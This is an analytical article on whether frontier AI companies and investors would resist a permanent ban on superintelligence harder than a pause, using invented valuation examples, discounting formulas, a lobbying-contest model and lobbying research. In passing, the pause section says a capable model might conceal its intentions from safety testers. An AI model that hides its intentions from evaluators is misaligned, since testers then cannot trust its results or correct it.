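# Industry and investor opposition to permanent and temporary limits on frontier AI

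## The claim and the kinds of limit it compares

Governments can limit the development of artificial intelligence temporarily or permanently. The companies that build the most capable models and their investors would lose money either way, but perhaps more from one than the other. A common claim is that they would fight a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, much harder than a pause, and that some of them could accept a pause or even want one. The reasoning is that a ban takes away income these companies expect, while a pause only delays it.

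On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Eleven days before the bill, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay favouring slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but politicians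 and executives now argue about bans, pauses and slower development all at once, and they often use these terms loosely.

### Four kinds of limit

All the proposals concern frontier AI: the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of training their successors.

A permanent ban is a legal prohibition with no end date and no stated condition for lifting it, though a later Congress can still repeal it. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. Executives who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Their companies could lose their federal charters and have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

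A conditional prohibition stays in force until stated conditions are met. The best-known example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories want to prohibit work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The press often reported this as a ban. Axios, in *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*, treated it as a call for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, treated it as a call for a moratorium. The statement sets no end date and doesn't specify who would judge whether its conditions have been met, so an investor cannot easily work out how long the prohibition would last. An investor who thinks scientists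 will never agree would price it as a permanent ban, while one who expects a breakthrough in safety research within three years would price it as a long pause.

A pause is a complete stop to specified development, with a set or expected end. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It set no maximum length, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures, but the laboratories largely ignored it.

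In a slowdown, which the companies call "pacing", development continues at a deliberately lower speed. Amodei's essay falls into this category, as does the message that two AI chief executives took to the UN Security Council on the day of the Sanders–Casar bill. Scripps News reported that they said they were willing to slow down and asked governments for global safety rules. A company can keep training, selling and raising money during a slowdown, which may be why executives endorse it more readily than a full stop.

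The "pause" in the Sanders–Casar bill has no end date, so despite its name it is a conditional prohibition by the definitions above. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A government can meet those conditions by hiring people and writing regulations, unlike a condition that requires scientists to agree. But a president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty.

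### Duration against scope

How long a limit lasts is separate from what it forbids. If two limits forbid the same thing, the permanent one costs a company at least as much as the temporary one, because a company under a pause can always act as if the pause were permanent by dismissing its researchers, selling its chips and turning to other business. If the limits forbid different things, the permanent one may cost less.

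The Sanders–Casar bill offers a way to test the claim because it includes both a permanent and a temporary limit. The permanent ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. If no such system exists when the bill is enacted, the ban would not force any company to withdraw a product. As Casar said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." Developers would have to give up superintelligence as a goal, but the ban would halt a particular training run only when the model approached the banned capabilities.

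The pause, by contrast, covers any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a figure invented for illustration), 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and 100,000 in about three. A frontier developer could hardly train a successor to its best model without crossing the threshold, so its main work would stop at once. At the start, and possibly for years, the temporary half of the bill would forbid far more than the permanent half.

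That result depends on the exact wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published before they introduced the bill, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, OpenAI released a model named Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reasons roughly as well as humans. Under "match or exceed", a regulator could have tried to apply the permanent ban to a product already on the market. Judging by press reports, the bill no longer included the word "match" when it was introduced.

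A second uncertainty is whether the bill bans AI that can build AI or modify itself. Casar has said that it also bans "AI building AI". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters a good deal for cost because, as Barnett points out, AI companies are already racing to automate their own research. On Casar's reading, the permanent ban would cover that work.

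A pause can also be narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the 2023 letter did not imply a stop to AI research in general or to the use of systems already on the market. The pause would have restricted only the few laboratories able to go beyond GPT-4, leaving others free to catch up. Other limits affect different firms. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Senate bill from March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would not ban any model, but it would probably affect chipmakers and lenders sooner than a ban on superintelligence would.

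The little that is known about the industry's response to the Sanders–Casar bill is consistent with this. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The pause is the temporary part of the bill, so this is what one would expect if companies looked first at a law's immediate effects. But the remark is weak evidence, because Casar is a sponsor of the bill and named no company. Companies may also simply not have taken the bill's ban seriously.

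### Who has money at stake, and how they can resist

Frontier developers, the companies that train frontier AI, have the most obvious stake. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Followers are companies whose best models trail the frontier. Chipmakers such as Nvidia sell processors to both groups. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft build data centres and rent out computing capacity, often on multi-year contracts. Lenders finance the data centres and chips, and want to be repaid even if the law prohibits training. Shareholders own what is left after everyone else has been paid. Barnett observes that investors will commit large sums on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving, citing the current construction of data centres. A limit on training can therefore also hurt companies that don't train models.

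People inside these firms want different things. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". So "opposition by a company" here means what management does with the company's money and lawyers.

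Management can oppose a limit by lobbying legislators and officials directly, suing to block or narrow a law, or moving the work abroad or threatening to. It can also spend on elections, chiefly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. It can try to sway public opinion too, and Barnett fears that AI companies will use their own systems to do this. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

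The length of a limit probably affects how opponents fight it as well as how much they spend. A lawsuit against a six-month pause might still be in court when the pause ended, and few companies would relocate their researchers and data centres to avoid losing half a year. Both steps could be worth the cost if the ban were permanent.

### The argument in five premises

Existing writing covers parts of the argument. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation, and not only for ordinary profit. He argues that people rise to lead these companies because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they likely expect enormous personal reward from it. He does not ask whether they would resist a ban harder than a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyse when a moratorium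 on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. In the model, two states each choose either to race, at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. A mutual pause becomes stable once both states consider the harm from losing control large enough relative to the gains from winning. However, the players are states, and the pause has no specified length, so the model cannot distinguish a ban from a temporary pause.

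Neither work sets out the whole comparison. The five premises below reconstruct an argument that people usually make in a sentence or two.

1. *A permanent ban destroys more value than a pause.* The value meant is the income at stake, written F: the present value of future income that depends on the systems a limit would forbid. For a ban on superintelligence alone, the crux is how much of a company's expected income really depends on superintelligence, and how much would come from better versions of what it sells now.

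2. *Larger losses bring more lobbying.* This sounds obvious and may still fail. A company that faces twice the loss need not spend twice as much, particularly if it can leave the spending to others in the industry or thinks that the ban will never pass.

3. *Lobbying changes the outcome.* If it does not, fierce opposition to a ban is no reason to prefer a pause. Barnett counts company influence among the obstacles to restraint but classes it as reversible, whereas he thinks it almost impossible to undo progress in algorithms.

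4. *Some companies lose little from a shared pause, or gain from it.* In January 2026 Hassabis said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The signatories of the 2023 letter included the heads of two smaller developers, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, as Fortune (2023) reported. President Trump finds the whole idea implausible: in answer to the September calls for a slower pace, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

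5. *Companies believe that a pause will end.* A pause delays income only if training resumes. To a company that expects repeated extensions, it is a ban under another name.

Companies' belief that a pause will end matters to both halves of the claim. Without it, they have no reason to oppose a pause less than a ban of the same scope, and those that might have welcomed a short stop would have much less reason to. They have historical grounds for doubt. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government ordered a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power. Other pauses have ended, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research that scientists began in 1974 and soon lifted.

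A pause on AI could also drag on for reasons specific to AI. If the law requires developers to prove that a new model is safe, they may be unable to, since a capable model might conceal its intentions from testers. Chips and research ideas would also accumulate during the pause, and a government might extend it for fear that ending it would cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. An executive who would accept a six-month delay might therefore still oppose a law that creates inspectors and chip monitoring, because a later government could use them to enforce a ban.

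## What a permanent ban and a pause would each cost a company

The cost of a pause depends on how much value income loses by being delayed. It loses value because the company could have invested the money in the meantime and because the income may never come. To compare sums due in different years, investors discount them, converting each to the amount they would accept today instead. At a discount rate of r a year, $1 due in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ dollars today. At 12 per cent, $100 due in one year is worth about $89 today, and $100 due in ten years about $32. A company's present value is the total of all its expected income, discounted this way.

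For this comparison, the company's value is its income from existing products, which neither limit forbids, plus F, the income at stake. The company's figures in the example and its variations are all invented.

### A worked example

Suppose the company's existing products earn $30bn a year for ever, after the cost of serving customers. Such an income is worth its yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so at 12 per cent these products are worth 30/0.12, or $250bn. The company also expects to launch products that the limit would bar, and to earn $100bn a year from them starting in year four. By the same rule, those products will be worth $833bn three years from now. Discounted to today, that gives an F of $593bn, so the whole company is worth $843bn.

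The $30bn is close to what a real frontier developer earns. Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company issues before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3bn and the cost of serving customers at $2.4bn. At that pace, Anthropic would have about $28bn a year left before paying for research, marketing and partner fees. The $100bn can't be compared with real earnings in this way, since nobody yet sells superintelligence.

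A permanent ban removes all of F, so the company loses $593bn, or 70 per cent of its value. A two-year pause delays every payment from the barred products by two years. At a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, the delay reduces F to 593/1.12², or $473bn, so the company loses $120bn, or 14 per cent of its value.

For a pause of T years the loss is F × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ), while the loss from a ban is simply F. Dividing the second by the first cancels F and leaves

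1 / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ).

At a discount rate of 12 per cent, a permanent ban would cost a company 4.9 times as much as a two-year pause. This ratio depends only on the length of the pause and the discount rate, so it is the same for a company with $1bn at stake as for one with $1trn.

The right discount rate for AI is uncertain. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses a required return of 15 per cent on AI capital, within a range of 10 to 25 per cent taken from the investment manager Vanguard. A venture investor, who backs young companies knowing that many will fail, might require 25 per cent. The table gives the loss from a ban as a multiple of the loss from a pause.

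| Length of pause | 12% discount rate | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 18.2 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Two years | 4.9 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Five years | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ten years | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

At any of these rates, a six-month pause, the minimum that the 2023 open letter asked for, costs a small fraction of what a ban costs. But an investor who discounts at 25 per cent a year values a dollar due in ten years at about 11 cents. For that investor, a ten-year pause costs about 89 per cent of F, nearly as much as a permanent ban, even if the law guarantees that the pause will end.

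Impatient investors also lose less, in dollars, from either limit. The barred products earn nothing until year four, so raising the discount rate from 12 to 25 per cent cuts F, and with it the cost of a ban, from $593bn to $205bn. The cost of a two-year pause falls from $120bn to $74bn.

### If companies doubt that a pause will end or a ban will last

Suppose the company now doubts the law's stated duration and sees a 30 per cent chance that the two-year pause will never end. It then has a 70 per cent chance of receiving the delayed income and otherwise receives nothing, so its expected loss is F × (1 − 0.7 × (1 + r)⁻ᵀ), or $262bn. That is more than twice the loss from a two-year pause that is certain to end. A guaranteed five-year pause would cost slightly less, at $257bn, so a company with these doubts would do better to accept it than a two-year pause that might never end.

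A later legislature could also repeal the ban. Suppose the chance of repeal is 5 per cent each year, which implies an average wait of 20 years. Let V be what the barred income is worth today under such a ban. A year from now, there is a 5 per cent chance that the ban has gone and the income is worth F, and a 95 per cent chance that the ban remains and the income is still worth V. Discounting by one year gives V = (0.05F + 0.95V)/(1 + r), which simplifies to V = 0.05F/(r + 0.05). The loss is F minus V, or F × r/(r + 0.05). In the example, it is $419bn instead of $593bn.

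With both doubts included, a ban costs only 1.6 times as much as a pause, down from 4.9. The ratio falls as the pause becomes more likely to turn permanent. It is 2.5 if that chance is 10 per cent and 1.2 if it is 50 per cent, and at about 63 per cent the two limits cost the same. The first premise therefore depends heavily on trust in the government that imposes the limit.

The repeal formula slightly understates the cost of a ban because it assumes that the company can start again where it left off on the day of repeal, even 20 years later. A company that had dismissed its researchers and sold its chips would recover less than F.

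### Costs and savings that the model leaves out

The example gives both limits the same scope, unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, whose pause is much broader than its ban. Given the ratio of 4.9, a permanent ban would cost the same $120bn as the two-year pause if it removed about a fifth of the income that the pause delays. A company that expects most of its growth to come from better coding tools and office assistants could reasonably prefer the narrow ban to the broad pause.

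A broad pause might also reduce the income from existing products, which the example holds steady. Analysts quoted in the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* said current models could keep serving customers, and one of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth. That is plausible for a few months but less so over two years, because AI products age quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI had fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024.

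Customers move to the newest model because it is available, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't mean that they would leave if no new model appeared. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the prospectus, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts. If the invented company's existing income fell by 20 per cent a year during a two-year pause and recovered fully in the third year, the pause would cost an extra $14bn. If income instead stayed at the lower level permanently, the extra cost would be $86bn. A permanent loss is less likely if the pause also stops rivals from releasing new models.

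The example also leaves out the cost of developing the barred products. Suppose development costs $50bn a year for three years, mostly for computing capacity, and that this spending has a present value of $120bn. If the company can cancel all of it, the company avoids the expense under a ban and postpones it under a pause. The ban then costs $473bn and the pause $96bn, so the ratio is still 4.9.

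Now suppose the company has signed contracts and must pay for all three years of capacity whatever happens. Under a ban, it pays for capacity it cannot use as intended, and its loss goes back up to $593bn. Under a two-year pause, it pays for two idle years, uses the third, and then must buy two more to finish the work, which raises its loss to $180bn. Fixed commitments add about a quarter to the cost of the ban but nearly double the cost of the pause. The ratio of the two losses falls to 3.3, so a company with large fixed bills has less reason to treat a pause as the mild option.

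Real developers are somewhere between these cases. Tom's Hardware reported that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9bn computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. A halt to training would therefore free much of Anthropic's computing capacity. But The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that Anthropic must book much of that capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

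Idle capacity is a smaller problem if the company can sell it. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. During a pause, it could use some of its training chips to serve paying customers, which would reduce the loss and might raise revenue for a while. That would probably work better for six months than for years, because the company ordered its future capacity expecting to have better models that people would pay more to use.

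Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that investors will not let companies slow down, partly because nobody can take back the computing capacity already built. They offer no valuation, and their argument is incomplete. Money already spent is gone with or without a limit, so it alone gives investors no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Their preference should depend on how much the chips can still earn under each limit and how much the company still has to pay.

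During a pause, a company would find it harder to keep its staff than its chips. Researchers who cannot train new models may move to other industries or countries, and the company will need time to rebuild its teams when it reopens its laboratory. If a two-year pause sets the work back by three years, the loss from the pause rises from $120bn to $171bn, and the loss from a permanent ban falls from 4.9 times that amount to 3.5 times.

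A pause, however, leaves the company with a valuable option, the right but not the obligation to build the barred products later. A permanent ban removes that option unless someone repeals the ban. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) criticises ordinary discounting for overlooking the value of such options. An analyst who applies a single growth rate to an AI company treats its plans as fixed, although managers can expand a project that passes a milestone and abandon one that fails.

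In the version of the example where the company can cancel its $120bn of development spending, suppose the barred products have an even chance of earning $200bn a year or nothing. Their expected income is still $100bn a year. Without a pause, the company has to spend the $120bn before it knows whether the products will earn anything. If it finds out during a two-year pause, it can drop the project if they will earn nothing and save the money. The pause then costs $48bn instead of $96bn, and a ban costs almost ten times as much as the pause.

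That only works if the company can learn something useful while it waits. It might learn from safety research or two more years of customer behaviour whether the products will sell. If the only way to find out is to train a larger model, the company learns nothing from a pause and the option adds little. Even in the favourable case, the company would wait only if it had to, because waiting still leaves it $48bn worse off.

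### Do AI valuations depend on superintelligence?

These calculations assume a value for F. If investors expect no profits from superintelligence, F is zero for a ban on superintelligence alone, and such a ban costs shareholders nothing.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the revenue that would justify the prices investors had paid. He assumed ten years of steady sales growth, followed by growth of 2 per cent a year, and a cash margin (the share of revenue left as cash) that rises from minus 10 per cent to a mature level. With a 15 per cent discount rate and a mature margin of 25 per cent, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.32trn in year ten to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852bn, and Anthropic would need $1.47trn to justify its May valuation of $965bn. With a 10 per cent discount rate and a mature margin of 40 per cent, the required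 revenues fall to $347bn and $386bn.

OpenAI's sales were then running at about $24bn a year. Had they stayed at that level for ever, they would have been worth about $96bn on Peterson's more generous assumptions, or 11 per cent of the price. So investors were paying mostly for growth, and Anthropic's newer figures give a similar result. Its $28bn a year after serving costs is worth $232bn at a 12 per cent discount rate. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* collects reports that value the company at $1.5trn to $2trn, and $232bn is 12 to 15 per cent of that.

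Growth is not the same as F, however, because a company might grow by selling permitted AI to many more people. Peterson finds that ordinary sales of access to models could support the valuations, under demanding conditions. In one illustration, OpenAI has 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats, which together bring in only $53bn a year. Even in the generous case, another $295bn would have to come from customers who pay by usage. Earning that much may require far more capable systems, or just far more customers. Peterson says he cannot establish what investors expected, including whether they counted on AI that improves itself.

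In his results, at the 15 per cent discount rate, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it is projected to earn after year ten. A two-year delay would reduce the value of that cash by about 24 per cent, while a permanent ban would remove all of the cash that came from superintelligence.

Wachter and Wachter asked what the largest builders of AI data centres must believe for their investment of about $2.45trn from 2024 to 2027 to break even. They found that the builders must believe the AI sector's productivity had already risen by a factor of about 2.7. On that reading, the spending makes sense without another leap in productivity, so a ban on superintelligence need not make it unprofitable. But for simplicity they set the chance of another leap before 2028 close to zero, and they acknowledge that hopes of one could account for part of the spending.

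For 2029 and 2030 they assumed a 50 per cent chance each year of another jump of the same size. In their model that prospect alone raises the capital that firms want from $1.67trn to $2.97trn, so a ban that ruled out such jumps would cut the higher figure by about 44 per cent. The 50 per cent is an assumption chosen to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and AI that the ban permitted might also produce the jump. The calculation still shows how a ban could hurt suppliers of chips and data centres even if superintelligence never arrived, because firms invest in advance for the chance of a breakthrough.

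Companies' spending is an imperfect guide to what they believe. Wachter and Wachter note that when the winner takes most of a market, each firm may invest as if it will win, and together they build too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a few very large companies hold most of the capital and have few other investments that are as attractive. They might build data centres on this scale without any firm view about when human-level AI will arrive.

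Bond prices offer evidence from investors with no direct stake in AI companies. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined yields on US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major models. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

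What those investors expect is less clear. In a standard model, people who expect to be much richer save less, so bond yields rise. The fall in yields could mean that investors expected consumption to grow more slowly, or that they thought an extreme outcome, either catastrophe or great abundance, was less likely. It could also mean that AI enriches people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. None of these explanations provides an estimate of the profits AI companies might earn from superintelligence.

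Some critics think such profits are largely imaginary. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence has no well-defined business model and that the economic case for it rests partly on long-term financial speculation. If that is right, a ban would destroy little real income. It could still destroy a great deal of shareholder wealth, because share prices based on expected profits fall when a ban rules those profits out, even if the expectation was mistaken. Investors who bought shares at those prices have the same reason to oppose the ban as investors whose forecasts were sound.

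Managers' expectations may matter more than the market's, since managers decide what a company lobbies against. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If the Sanders–Casar ban covers "AI building AI", as Casar has said it does, F for Anthropic would include much of the growth it has described to investors, not just a distant superintelligence product. A ban that also bound its rivals would remove the danger of losing to them, but Anthropic would still give up the income it hopes to earn from the plan.

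## Whether larger losses bring stronger lobbying

In the invented example, a permanent ban costs the company $593bn and a two-year pause $120bn. The second premise is that the company would therefore lobby harder against the ban, and the third is that its lobbying would affect whether the law passes.

### Concentrated interests and the rules they want

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little. A citizen who would gain $10 from a law has little reason to spend a day campaigning for it, while a company that would lose billions can afford a permanent office in Washington. Within an industry, however, lobbying that defeats a law benefits every company the law would have hurt, including those that paid nothing. Each company is therefore tempted to let the others pay, which economists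 call free riding. The temptation is weaker in a small group, where each member gets a larger share of the benefit.

Only a handful of companies train frontier AI, so they should find it fairly easy to organise. Chipmakers, cloud companies and lenders would add money to the lobbying but also more opportunities to free-ride. People who support limits because they think superintelligence might kill them have far more than $10 at stake, but Olson's argument applies to them too, because one person's campaigning hardly changes the outcome.

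According to ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on economics and politics, the economist George Stigler adopted Olson's conclusion that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) claims that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. They often prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. He noted that the US airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. He treated rules that really hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

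One of Stigler's tests comes close to testing the second premise. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, and railways wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railways less because the average railway journey was longer. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway. The railways seem to have won more protection where they had more to lose. But Stigler measured the laws, not the lobbying, and a comparison of states in one period cannot prove that the railways caused the difference.

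Another article in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses in Stigler's essay. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view. Rules that improve health or safety can still reduce competition, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. The US banking reforms of 2010, for example, drove many smaller banks out of the market.

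If that also holds for AI, companies might put part of their lobbying effort into shaping a pause, because expensive safety tests or licences could protect established developers from newcomers once training resumed. A permanent ban would leave no future market in superintelligence, so a developer that hopes to build it would have less to gain from bargaining over the terms and more from stopping the law.

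### Lobbying as a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock modelled lobbying as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose the industry would lose V₁ if a law passed, and the law's supporters would lose V₂ if it failed. If the industry spends x₁ and the supporters spend x₂, the industry wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂).

Each side keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected gain. For the industry, that point comes when V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1, and for the supporters when V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Together these conditions mean that the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. The industry spends

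V₁²V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)²

and wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂).

The table applies these formulas to the losses from the example. All amounts are in billions of dollars, and all are invented.

| Case | Industry's stake | Supporters' stake | Industry spends | Supporters spend | Industry's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause | 120 | 100 | 30 | 25 | 55% |
| Permanent ban | 593 | 100 | 73 | 12 | 86% |
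| Pause, supporters with more at stake | 120 | 1,000 | 11 | 96 | 11% |
| Ban, supporters with more at stake | 593 | 1,000 | 139 | 234 | 37% |
| Ban, supporters' stake also 4.9 times as large | 593 | 494 | 147 | 122 | 55% |
| Pause, loss split among five companies | 5 × 24 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 19% |
| Ban, loss split among five companies | 5 × 119 | 100 | 29 | 25 | 54% |

From the first row to the second, the industry's stake rises almost fivefold but its spending only two and a half times. Its chance of winning still rises from 55 to 86 per cent, partly because the supporters expect to lose and halve their spending. On these numbers, a ban would be much harder to pass than a pause.

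That pattern depends on the industry starting as the stronger side. If supporters of the limits have $1trn at stake, the industry expects to lose the fight over a pause and spends only $11bn opposing it. The industry spends 12 times as much against a ban, and the supporters also spend more instead of giving up.

The supporters' stake might also be larger for a permanent ban, since people who fear superintelligence would presumably pay more for it than for a two-year delay. If their stake grows in the same proportion as the industry's, both sides spend 4.9 times as much and the industry's chance of winning stays at 55 per cent. The ban is less likely to pass than the delay only if the industry's stake grows by a larger proportion than the supporters' does.

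The last two rows show the effect of free riding when five companies share the loss equally and each decides alone how much to spend. Each counts only its own loss, so together they spend what one company with a fifth of the total stake would spend. Against a ban, they spend $29bn instead of $73bn and win about half the time. Free riding weakens them even more against a pause, which widens the gap between the two limits. Real AI companies can pool money through trade associations, so they probably fall between five isolated firms and a single body.

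### Why companies spend so little

All of these budgets are unrealistically large. Even in the first row, the industry spends $30bn on one law, ten times what candidates, parties and organisations raised for all the US national elections of 2000. Tullock raised this problem in 1972 by asking why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth.

In *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found that political contributions were still small relative to the government money at stake, three decades after this was first raised as a puzzle. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2m to candidates and parties in 2000, a year in which the government spent about $134bn on defence contracts. Legal limits did not explain the small sums. Only 4 per cent of contributions from political action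 committees, the bodies through which companies and unions give to candidates, came near the $10,000 limit, and two in five of the 500 largest US companies had no such committee.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign contributions buy little influence. They reviewed nearly 40 earlier studies of votes in Congress, and about three quarters of the results showed either no significant effect of money or an effect in the wrong direction. They also analysed House members' ratings from the US Chamber of Commerce from 1978 to 1994. When they compared each member's record across years, changes in contributions had no detectable effect on votes. Most of the money came from individuals, who the researchers believed give to politics much as they give to charity.

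If money has so little effect, a company facing five times the loss may see no point in giving five times as much. But Ansolabehere and colleagues studied only contributions to candidates, which are one of several ways to influence a law, and they wrote before super PACs existed. Few of the laws in their data would have closed a company's main line of work. A company that gives almost nothing when a subsidy is at risk might spend more if a law threatened to end its business.

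### What lobbying achieves

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) estimates how much lobbying spending changed the chance that energy policies would pass Congress. It covers 538 policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law, and groups the main energy lobbyists into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. The estimated average change in a policy's chance of passing was about 0.05 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.4.

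Lobbying was still profitable on average, with estimated returns in Kang's study of 137 to 152 per cent, or about $1.40 to $1.50 in net gain for each dollar spent. The average policy was worth more than $500m to a coalition, so even a tiny change in its chance of becoming law was valuable. The coal coalition spent an average of about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and valued the average policy at $802m.

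Blocking a policy was much easier than promoting one. By Kang's estimate, a lone opponent who spent $3m could cut a policy's chance of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points, while a lone supporter could add at most 0.05 points for the same money. Earlier research she cites suggests this is because a bill's supporters have to win in committee, in both chambers and with the president, whereas opponents need to win only once. Opponents can also dwell on the unknown consequences of change. This asymmetry would help the AI industry against both a ban and a pause, but it is less certain than the small overall effect, because it disappears when Kang uses a different formula for how spending affects a policy's chances.

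Kang's results are less informative about whether larger losses bring more lobbying. Lobbying reports show a company's total spending but not how much it spent on each policy. Kang estimated those amounts by assuming that companies spend until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, so her estimates already assume a link between stakes and spending.

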